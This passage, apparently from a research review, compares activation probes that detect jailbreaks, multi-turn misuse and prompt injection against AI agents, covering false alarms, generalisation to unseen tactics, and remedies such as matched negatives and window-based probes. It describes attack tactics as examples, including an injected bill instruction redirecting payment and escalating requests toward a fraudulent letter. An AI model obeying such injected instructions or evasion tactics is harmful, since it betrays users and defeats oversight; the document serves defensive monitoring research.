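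Kulkarni also tested three ready-made safety tools. Lakera Guard detected 95.2% of attacks but flagged 76.3% of harmless conversations. PromptGuard and LLM Guard detected 20–29% of attacks and flagged 16–28% of harmless conversations. The comparison favors the probe because it was trained on all three data sources and the tools were trained on none of them. On a source left out of its training data, the probe did no better than these tools.

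A probe trained on one target model didn't work on another. Models represent text in different ways, so Kulkarni tested transfer with the five movement measures alone. The score was F1, which combines the share of attacks detected (d) with the share of flags that are correct (p):

F1 = 2 × d × p / (d + p)

F1 averaged 50.4% on other models and 63–73% on the probe's own model. Kulkarni calls 50.4% close to random, but chance isn't fixed at 50% for F1. If F1 counts conversations, flagging every conversation in the combined test set would give d = 1, p = 963 / 1,797 and an F1 of about 70%. By that standard, the movement measures were hardly useful even on the model they came from. The poor transfer is therefore better evidence about those five measures than about whether models represent intent in similar ways.

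### High-stakes probes on real text

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* is often cited as evidence that synthetic training data can work. Its probes are designed to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as a request for urgent medical advice. These conversations need not involve misuse, and some misuse, like asking for help with a minor scam, might not be high-stakes.

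GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples. It first wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, with the same setting and people. It then wrote a message for each situation, varying the tone, length, language and format. The researchers discarded examples with unclear stakes and examples that a word-count classifier could label from giveaway words such as "trivial".

The probes were tested on six outside datasets, five of them human, including medical transcripts, conversations between doctors and patients, and prompts written by human red teamers. On Llama 3.3 70B, the best probe had a mean AUROC of 0.916. Probes on Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.913 and 0.887. A classifier that used only word frequencies did much worse.

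At a 1% false positive rate, however, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* therefore recommends using probes as a first filter, with a threshold that may allow 20–40% false positives, rather than as a safeguard that acts on users directly.

Several choices made the test easier than monitoring real traffic. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the definition of "high-stakes" stayed the same. The researchers removed ambiguous test cases, which a deployed probe would have to score. They also used development data from four of the six datasets to improve their methods, so only two datasets were completely new. The probes did well on one, a set of red-teaming prompts. On the other, which contains text about mental health, they did worse than almost every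 language-model monitor, and the researchers could not explain why.

Hand-written examples show that the probe still responds to individual words. It gave a high score to an example about someone who had collected a food delivery through an emergency exit, and the score dropped when the researchers removed the word "emergency". It could also give too low a score to a request that promoted "responsible money laundering". A high AUROC on human text therefore doesn't prove that the probe has learned the intended property.

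### Anthropic's probes on red teamers' prompts

The closest positive result on deliberate misuse comes from single prompts about biological weapons. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained probes at Anthropic on about 70,000 synthetic prompts. Half were attempts to get information about making biological weapons, and half were harmless. Claude 3.5 models wrote the prompts, some of which were then automatically translated into other languages, encoded in ciphers or put into jailbreak templates.

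The test attacks included about 2,500 prompts that human red teamers had used successfully against other Anthropic models. The other 4,000 or so were dangerous questions altered by transformations, only some of which had been used in training. Many of the harmless test prompts sounded dangerous.

Cunningham and colleagues measured performance with a version of AUROC that covers only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. It puts these rates on a log scale, so 0.1% to 1% counts as much as 1% to 10%.

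One probe scored every token and took the highest moving average of the scores. Another used the activation after a short added question about whether the prompt was harmful. Both performed about as well as separate classifiers that needed 2% to 9% of the main model's computation. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest classifier tested. Cunningham and colleagues attribute its weakness to long prompts, in which a short dangerous passage has little effect on the mean.

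The score combines the red teamers' prompts with the transformed questions, so the probes may have done worse on the human prompts than the overall result suggests. The result shows that synthetic training can produce a competitive probe for a test that includes human attacks. But without a score from a probe trained on human attacks for comparison, we can't tell how much performance is lost by training on synthetic data instead.

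The red teamers were attacking different classifiers and didn't know about the probes. Someone who could see which prompts the probes block might find ways around them, and Cunningham and colleagues did not test this.

They also found that results on synthetic validation data did not reliably predict results on the final test. In addition to the probes, they trained classifiers by retraining only the last layers of a large model. These classifiers had a clearly higher error on the validation data than fully trained models with the same test performance. Choosing a detector by its synthetic validation score could therefore lead to rejecting one that works equally well on new attacks.

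### Human-written jailbreaks against real chats

Synthetic harmless conversations can be as misleading as synthetic attacks. In two studies, the detector's clearest failure was flagging ordinary users' chats. The gradient-based detector that Sheta and colleagues tested flagged 90.9% of real chats at a threshold set with synthetic ones, close to the 99.1% in Kulkarni's study.

The detector's AUROC of 0.76 on human jailbreaks against real chats is for windows of three user messages. With one message at a time, the AUROC was 0.81, and the detector caught 51% of the jailbreaks at a 10% false positive rate. It caught 40% with three-message windows and 32% when it read all the user's messages together. Performance also varied by tactic:

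| Tactic | Conversations | AUROC, one message at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | 32 | 0.90 |
| Request Framing | 68 | 0.90 |
| Output Format | 23 | 0.89 |
| Hidden Intention Streamline | 109 | 0.80 |
| Obfuscation | 156 | 0.79 |
| Direct Request | 146 | 0.76 |

Open requests had the lowest AUROC, which is surprising because the detector's reference direction comes from single unsafe prompts. People may notice the harmful goal most easily in an open request, but the detector's performance across attacks evidently does not match how obvious the harm is to them.

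Sheta and colleagues tried changing the detector in three ways to handle real chats. They subtracted a baseline for the conversation's context, removed directions associated with harmless conversation, and built the reference from multi-turn attacks instead of single prompts. None of these did better than the original detector. The last comparison used only 20 attacks and 20 harmless conversations, so it is weak evidence against multi-turn references.

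This detector did worse on successful Crescendo attacks written by a language model than on human attacks. It could not distinguish the Crescendo attacks from real chats when it scored one message at a time, and its AUROC fell to 0.31 when it scored three-message windows. A detector that works on human jailbreaks may therefore fail on automated ones, so the attacker's tactic can matter more than whether a person or a model wrote the messages.

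### Why do the results differ so much?

One reason is that the studies test different properties. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) compared probes for three properties: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. All three used the same type of probe and the same four models to write the training data. The probes were trained on up to 590 synthetic examples and tested on fourteen sets from existing datasets, many with human text.

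The table gives the mean AUROC on Gemma 3 27B across the four generators. A general prompt gave the generator only a definition of the property and one example. A detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the test.

| Property | Synthetic data, general prompt | Synthetic data, detailed prompt | Data from the test source |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
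| Harmful reply | 0.89 | 0.89 | At least 0.98 |
| Reply follows the instruction | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The last column gives reference scores from probes trained on other examples from the same test sources. With general prompts, AUROC was about 0.10 lower than the reference for high-stakes situations and 0.27 lower for following instructions. Training on the test source gave an AUROC of about 0.98 for every property, so the activations contained the necessary information, and the training data accounts for most of the gap.

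Checkervarty attributes the difference to how well a probe trained on one kind of conversation works on another. When a probe was trained on one kind of synthetic conversation and tested on the other kinds, its AUROC was 0.98 for high-stakes situations, 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for following instructions. With examples from existing datasets instead of newly generated ones, the figures fell to 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59. A held-out test that uses only synthetic conversations can therefore overstate how well a probe handles new kinds of conversation.

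Multi-turn misuse wasn't one of the three properties. It may transfer less well than high-stakes situations, which a probe can often recognise from the subject alone. In the letter to pensioners, the subject is charity fundraising throughout, and only the last request reveals the fraud. Checkervarty's closest test to human misuse compares ordinary requests with the most harmful attempts by human red teamers. Probes for harmful replies had an AUROC of 0.74 on it, compared with 0.93–0.97 on the other three test sets for that property. The test has 134 examples, and its labels mark harm rather than intent across several messages.

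The studies also differ in how much harmless text their probes trained on and how varied it was. Kulkarni's synthetic-only probe trained on 240 harmless conversations, all written by one model and on subjects close to those of the attacks. The high-stakes probes trained on thousands of low-stakes examples on subjects ranging from pets to space, and Anthropic's probes trained on about 35,000 harmless prompts. This could explain much of the difference in false alarms, but no study has varied the amount and range of harmless text while keeping everything else the same.

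Which tokens a probe uses may matter too. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, probes that used only the last token performed consistently badly, while those that combined all tokens did best. Kulkarni's probe uses only the last token at each turn.

The headline figures are not directly comparable, because 99.1% is a false positive rate at a fixed threshold and 0.91 is an AUROC. A fair comparison would report both measures for each probe, along with the detection rate after resetting the threshold on separate human chats. It would also need human attackers to pursue the same goals as in the synthetic attacks, and other people to hold harmless conversations on the same subjects. The gap between a probe trained on the synthetic set and one trained on the human set would then show how much performance drops because of the change of writer.

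## What makes probes hold up better on unseen attacks?

Kulkarni cut false alarms by mixing data sources and labelling each turn, but the standard fixes Fomin tried barely changed accuracy on held-out datasets. Other researchers have had more success by changing the harmless training examples, the point at which the probe reads the model, or how the probe combines evidence across tokens. None of them tested a misuse probe on a multi-turn tactic missing from its training data, so the results below come from related problems.

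### Matched negatives

Kale and Vishwanath study prompt injection, where the user is innocent and the attack arrives in the output of an agent's tools. They run six open models about 23,000 times each in AgentDojo's four simulated applications (banking, office work, Slack and travel booking).

The standard training data comes from attacked runs. The moment just after the agent reads injected text counts as an attack, and every other moment counts as harmless. But injections arrive at predictable points and make the tool output longer, so predictions from position and length alone reached AUROCs of 0.91–0.98 on the standard test, and predictions from position alone reached 0.80–0.86.

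Kale and Vishwanath therefore compare each attack with other versions of the same moment in the same task. For example, a user asks the agent to pay a December bill. In the attack, the bill contains a formatted block, signed with the user's name, that tells the agent to send money to a different account. The other versions are:

- the clean twin, which is the same bill without the block;
- the harmless look-alike, which has the same block with a notice that a planning review has moved to Friday;
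- the harmless instruction, a plain sentence for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop;
- the plain-text attack, which asks for the money without the formatting.

A good probe flags only the original attack and the plain-text attack. The standard probe had a median AUROC of 0.99 on the standard test and 0.87 when ranking attacks above their clean twins. It had learned something about the injection, but at a threshold of 0.5 it still flagged 80% of the clean twins.

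The remedy adds twins and look-alikes to the training data as harmless examples, along with other moments from clean runs. It also adds plain-text attacks, so that formatting alone doesn't predict the label. The additions are small. In the test on familiar applications, each model's training data already had 12,000–19,000 harmless moments and gained 445–584 look-alikes and as many twins.

Kale and Vishwanath also used a different training method for the classifier, so they applied that method to the standard data to separate its effect from the effect of the data. "Familiar" below means new tasks in the same four applications. "New" means the probe was trained on two applications and tested on the other two. All figures are medians over the six models.

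| Test | Standard probe | Changed classifier, standard data | Changed classifier, matched negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar: clean twins flagged | 80% | 59% | 17% |
| Familiar: look-alikes flagged | 98% | 95% | 11% |
| Familiar: harmless instructions flagged | 90% | 81% | 33% |
| Familiar: plain-text attacks flagged | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| Familiar: AUROC, attack against twin | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
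| New: clean twins flagged | 70% | 39% | 6% |
| New: look-alikes flagged | 94% | 81% | 10% |
| New: harmless instructions flagged | 82% | 58% | 15% |
| New: plain-text attacks flagged | 95% | 89% | 58% |
| New: AUROC, attack against twin | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

In familiar applications, false alarms fell sharply and the probe still flagged nearly all the attacks. The matching mattered more than the extra data. In a separate comparison, adding twins cut the share of twins flagged from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of clean moments from other positions cut it only to 45%. Each kind of negative mostly fixed only the shortcut it targeted. The probe still flagged 89% of look-alikes when trained with twins alone, and 37% of twins when trained with look-alikes alone.

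The results in new applications are harder to interpret. The probe flagged only 58% of plain-text attacks, although it separated them from their twins better than the standard probe did (AUROC 0.85 versus 0.78). Its scores were lower overall, so the default threshold was too high for many attacks. Lower scores probably also explain part of the fall in false alarms, because the AUROC for separating formatted attacks from their twins hardly changed.

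Comparing the probes at equal false positive rates avoids this problem. With the threshold set to flag 5% of twins in new applications, matched negatives raised detection from 78% to 96% on Qwen3-8B and from 30% to 82% on Gemma-4-31B. They made little difference on gpt-oss-20b and slightly lowered detection on two Nemotron models. On Qwen3.5-9B, both probes caught less than a third of the attacks.

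A developer who can set the threshold on an application's own traffic may gain less from matched negatives, because a threshold that flags 1% of normal tool outputs is already higher than most twins' scores. At that threshold in new applications, the standard probe caught a median 87% of the attacks that had succeeded against the agent, compared with 74% for the probe with matched negatives. When the threshold came from the training applications instead, the standard probe caught 80% and the probe with matched negatives caught 82%.

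Training on harmless look-alikes also helped less with attack formats that the look-alikes didn't cover. Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other attack templates, which the probe had seen in training only as attacks. The probe wrongly flagged 49% of these notices in familiar applications and 21% in new ones. Those rates were lower than the 92% and 69% for a probe trained without look-alikes, but higher than the rates for look-alikes in the format covered in training.

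The same data also helped a text classifier, so the improvement doesn't depend on activations. In familiar applications, the share of look-alikes the classifier flagged fell from 81% to 4%. But its threshold transferred badly to new applications. With a threshold set on the training applications, the classifier caught only 38% of successful attacks in new ones, while the probe caught 82%.

AgentDojo reuses one attacker account in each application, such as a single bank account number. A probe could still learn to recognise that account as a shortcut, which could make the results in familiar applications look too good.

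### A proposal for multi-turn misuse

The same approach could work for conversations, but it would need to be constructed differently because the harmful goal comes from the user. The proposed design below uses the letter to pensioners as an example.

| Version | How to build it | Example | Label of the last turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Keep the original | Three questions about charity appeals, then a request to make elderly readers pay today without calling family | Harmful |
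| Clean twin | Replace the message that reveals the harmful goal | The same three questions, then a request for large print | Harmless |
| Look-alike | Run the same tactic and attacker model with a harmless goal | Gradual escalation towards a detailed sourdough recipe | Harmless |
| Plain request | Ask for the harmful result without the tactic | An open request for the fraudulent letter | Harmful |

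The target model should write a new reply wherever the user's messages change, since an old reply could reveal the label. Twins and look-alikes should also have the same number of turns as their attacks. Every tactic used in training needs look-alikes as well as attacks, because Kale and Vishwanath's look-alikes helped only partly with other formats.

An injection is usually one block of text that a designer can delete to make the benign twin. But a user may steer the conversation over several messages, so changing only the last one can leave some of the steering in the twin. The designer then has to replace the messages from the point where the steering starts, which makes the pair less similar. Twins may also delay detection, because training on a pair that shares its first three messages makes the probe less likely to flag misuse before the fourth.

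*SafeDream* (2026), a paper on early detection of jailbreaks, describes a simpler way to produce matched conversations. It takes the topic from an attack's first message and has GPT-4o write a harmless conversation on that topic with a similar number of turns. Three safety classifiers then check every turn, and GPT-4o rewrites the conversation if any classifier flags a turn. *SafeDream* applies this procedure to three multi-turn attack collections, including SafeDialBench.

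*SafeDream* claims that only the gradual loss of safety then separates attacks from harmless conversations. This is too strong, because the writer can also differ. Annotators wrote the user's messages in SafeDialBench, while GPT-4o writes their harmless counterparts. The safety check also discards harmless conversations that a classifier flags as dangerous, though these are the most useful for a probe. Having people review the flagged conversations would keep more of the harmless ones.

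Ordinary chat logs can't easily fill this role. Hu and colleagues note that real harmless conversations rarely have the structure of a jailbreak, so for their test set they generated harmless conversations with increasing complexity, changes of topic and many turns.

To test the proposal, the designer would hold out one tactic together with its twins and look-alikes, then score all four versions for that tactic. The designer should also reset the threshold, because a probe that flags fewer twins may just be scoring everything lower.

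### A classification instruction before the probe reads

Appending text after the user's message changes where the probe reads without changing its training examples. A language model stores intermediate results for each token as it processes a prompt. A monitor can extend this stored state with a short suffix, read the activation at the end of the suffix, and then discard the extension. The model doesn't have to process the prompt twice, and its reply to the user doesn't change.

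David and colleagues first used such a suffix to deal with typing errors. A typo rotated the activation at its own token by 43–56 degrees, but the rotation fell below 15% of that within about ten tokens. Adding about three ordinary errors to each message, many near the end, lowered a last-token probe's detection rate from 97.4% to 85.4% at a 1% false positive rate. Reading the activation after a suffix reduced this loss from 12.0 points to 0.6, while training on text with errors reduced it to 3.7. These figures come from random splits, so they show robustness to spelling changes, not to new data sources.

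The suffix can also tell the model what to do with the prompt. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) showed that task instructions improve probes for moderation, question answering and sentiment. To find out which part of the instruction helps, David and Fomin compared several suffixes of similar length. One stated an unrelated fact about the ocean, and another asked the model to read the message carefully. Others asked it to begin its answer by classifying the input, either as malicious or benign, or as A or B with neither letter defined.

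They tested the suffixes on single prompts from 13 benchmarks, nine of which contain attacks, and held out one dataset at a time. They ranked each held-out dataset's attacks against the same pool of harmless prompts. The scores come from probes trained in different folds, so the changes in score are more informative than the scores themselves. The table gives the mean change in percentage points compared with no suffix.

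| Suffix | Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated fact | AUROC | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Read carefully | AUROC | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify as A or B | AUROC | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | AUROC | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |
| Read carefully | Detection at 1% false positives | −9.1 | +4.7 | +17.3 |
| Classify as A or B | Detection at 1% false positives | −8.4 | +4.2 | +17.6 |
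| Classify as malicious or benign | Detection at 1% false positives | +19.6 | +4.5 | +24.2 |

The instruction with named classes improved AUROC in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. It helped most where the probe had been weak. On Llama, AUROC rose from 80.9 to 91.1 for HarmBench, but only by about a point for AdvBench, which was already at 98.3. Qwen's gains were small, partly because most of its scores were already high.

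David and Fomin conclude that the ranking improves because the model is asked to classify the input, not because of what the classes mean. Classes labeled A and B performed within one AUROC point of the named classes on Llama and Gemma. The choice of classes still had some effect on Llama, where asking the model to classify the input by grammar raised AUROC by 2.0 points and asking it to classify by length lowered it by 1.6.

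The largest improvement in the study came from adding a suffix, and it seems to have little to do with classification. For Gemma, David and Fomin left out one attack source, computed the difference between the mean activations of the remaining attacks and harmless prompts, and used that direction to detect the omitted source. The AUROC rose from 0.74 without a suffix to about 0.93 with one, but any suffix had this effect, including the unrelated fact. Llama and Qwen started at 0.93 and 0.96 and hardly changed. The end of the user's message may be a bad place to read Gemma's activations.

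Probes that combine all tokens show a similar pattern. They improved in 110 of 120 comparisons, but the unrelated fact often helped almost as much as a classification instruction. At one Gemma layer, the unrelated fact raised the AUROC of a probe based on the highest-scoring tokens from 90.8 to 95.3, and naming the classes raised it to 95.4.

### What the content-free labels imply about intent

The labels A and B produced gains similar to those from the named classes, so an instruction doesn't need to mention harm to improve ranking on unseen datasets. The improvement therefore isn't evidence that the probe has started to detect intent. If only the named classes had helped, there would be a stronger case that the instruction makes the model judge whether a request is malicious and that the probe detects this judgement.

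The result also doesn't show that the model ignores intent. A model with safety training might divide prompts into harmful and harmless ones even when A and B are undefined. Alternatively, asking the model to classify might make many properties of a prompt easier to read, including ones that serve as shortcuts. David and Fomin suggest using the same suffix with a probe for something unrelated to safety, such as the type of task. If A and B helped that probe just as much, the second explanation would be more likely.

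Naming the classes did help at strict thresholds. On Llama's HarmBench prompts, the probe detected 24.2% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate without a suffix, 4.5% with a suffix that used A and B, and 44.8% with one that named the classes. The named classes did better than A and B on all nine datasets for both Llama and Gemma. A judgement of malice may still contribute something, though David and Fomin caution that measurements at a single strict threshold are noisy.

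For a multi-turn misuse probe, the instruction could ask the model to classify the user's goal across the whole conversation. Nobody has shown that this helps with unseen tactics. A test should include the A and B version and an unrelated suffix. Otherwise, a gain from moving the reading position could be mistaken for a gain from asking about intent.

### Probes that read more of the text

A probe that reads only one token can miss a harmful request inside a longer prompt. *Before the Last Token* (2026) tested last-token probes on Llama, Mistral and OLMo3. The probes were trained on plain harmful requests and missed many similar requests inside jailbreak templates. They also flagged some harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so lowering the threshold to catch more harmful requests would have added false alarms.

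Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens can miss a short harmful request in a long prompt, a weakness that Cunningham and colleagues saw. Suppose a probe gives each of 20 consecutive harmful tokens a score of 5 and every other token −1, and flags a prompt if its final score is above zero. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the mean is 0.2, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the mean is almost −1, so the probe misses the same request. If the final score were instead the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, it would be 5 for both prompts, and the probe would flag both.

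Kramár and colleagues use this idea in their selected probe for Gemini. A small neural network first transforms each token's activation. For a window of ten tokens ending at position t, the probe then computes

s_t = Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j

where v_j is the score of token j, α_j is a learned weight for how much that token matters, and the sums cover the ten tokens. The final score is the highest s_t in the prompt.

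Their test covers requests for help with cyberattacks. The long prompts contain a request buried in computer code, and the harmless ones average more than 900,000 tokens. For the last column, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as part of a narrative, and a rewrite counted only if the target still gave a sufficiently harmful answer.

| Classifier | Multi-turn attacks detected | Harmless multi-turn flagged | Long attacks detected | Harmless long prompts flagged | Narrative attacks detected |
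|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over all tokens | 36.7% | 8.2% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 52.4% |
| Attention over all tokens | 64.1% | 3.3% | 12.1% | 0.0% | 56.6% |
| The same, also trained on long prompts | 70.7% | 4.9% | 98.7% | 1.2% | 64.5% |
| Attention in ten-token windows | 73.7% | 11.5% | 97.0% | 1.2% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 86.5% | 19.7% | 93.9% | 0.7% | 79.4% |

The window-based probe caught 97% of long attacks without training on any long prompts. The ordinary attention probe caught only 12.1% without long training prompts and 98.7% with them, but including them made training 22 times as expensive. With 98.7% as a rough reference score, the ordinary probe's generalisation gap is nearly 87 points. The window-based probe mostly avoids this gap by combining tokens in a better way.

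The same change did little for narrative attacks, which were also absent from training. The window-based probe detected 57.5% of them, compared with 56.6% for attention over the whole prompt. A narrative changes how the request appears to the model wherever it occurs, so finding the right part of the prompt isn't enough. Training on long prompts was associated with a somewhat larger gain, to 64.5%.

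The training data included 41 synthetic multi-turn attacks among 3,175 examples. Like the test attacks, these escalate from ambiguous questions to openly malicious requests, so the multi-turn column doesn't show that the probes can detect an unseen tactic. The main results include no probe trained without the 41 attacks, so it isn't clear how much they helped.

The false positive rates in the multi-turn test are also imprecise. They are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test had 61 harmless conversations. The window-based probe's 11.5% would then be seven false alarms, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 22%.

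The threshold explains part of the difference between classifiers. In an alternative analysis, Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks one fifth of their usual weight when choosing the probe and its threshold. The window-based design then flagged 1.6% of harmless multi-turn conversations, but its detection rate for multi-turn attacks fell to 60.6%.

Taking a maximum can also cause false alarms, because a long prompt contains more passages that the probe could wrongly flag. One variant that used the highest-scoring tokens instead of windows caught every long attack, but it also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts and 70% of harmless multi-turn conversations.

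*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* tries to reduce such false alarms by averaging the eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens. It also penalises isolated peaks in harmless training examples. On biological topics, these changes raised detection by about 36% relative to strong earlier probes, at a 1% false positive rate. The gain on general high-stakes text was much smaller, at most 1.1 points on a version of AUROC that emphasises low false positive rates. Adjacent windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so one very suspicious token can still raise all eight. The penalty on isolated peaks may therefore matter as much as the averaging.

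Kramár and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the prompts with uncertain probe scores. Sending it about 8% of prompts gave a lower overall error than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide. This method doesn't help with new attacks that get very low scores, like many of those that Biswas's text classifiers missed.

### More varied training data

Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation needs both a suitable probe design and varied training data. Their long-prompt experiment supports this for prompt length, but adding one kind of data won't necessarily help with another. Kale and Vishwanath saw little improvement from training on more application types. Going from two applications to three changed the AUROC against clean twins on the remaining application by at most 0.04, and sometimes lowered it.

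A developer may have only a few examples of a new tactic. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports that useful probes may need very few positive examples if there are plenty of negative ones. This would make it practical to retrain a probe soon after a new attack appears. But one of the tasks was spam detection, which is easy for current models, and according to the paper, the result may not extend to more complex concepts. In the same study, a language model generated more positive examples, but human reviewers found some of them very similar, and near-duplicates would add little coverage of a tactic.

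### Which problem does each remedy fix?

A probe can perform worse on an unseen attack because it raises false alarms, ranks inputs poorly or can't handle some kinds of input. The remedies affect these problems differently.

| Remedy | False alarms | Ranking | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched negatives | Large reduction on harmless text that resembles attacks | Better in familiar applications, mixed in new ones | No new attack tactics |
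| Classification instruction | No direct fix; named classes improve detection at strict thresholds | Up to about four AUROC points on unseen datasets | No new attack tactics |
| Window-based probe | Can increase them | Not reported separately | Much better on long prompts, little change on narrative attacks |
| More varied training data | Depends on the harmless examples | Depends on the similarity between training and test data | Better for the kinds of input added |

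Matched negatives are the natural choice when a probe flags harmless conversations that share an attack's structure. If resetting the threshold still leaves attacks and harmless conversations mixed together, a classification instruction is easy to try. A probe that works on smaller parts of the text is the right fix for missed requests in long conversations. When a reference probe trained on the missing tactic does well and the others do not, the most direct remedy is to train on more tactics.

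Combining the remedies could reveal problems that don't appear when each is tested separately. Suppose a window-based probe gives its highest score to the second message of an attack, and the clean twin has the same first three messages. The probe sees identical activations for those messages, so both conversations get the same score unless a later window scores higher.

A controlled experiment could train eight probes, one for each combination of using or not using matched negatives, a classification instruction and windows, and test them all on the same held-out tactics. A separate comparison could test more varied training data while keeping the total number of attacks fixed. The results for each probe should include its detection rate at a 1% false positive rate on ordinary chats, the share of twins and look-alikes it flags at that threshold, and its AUROC for attacks against their twins.
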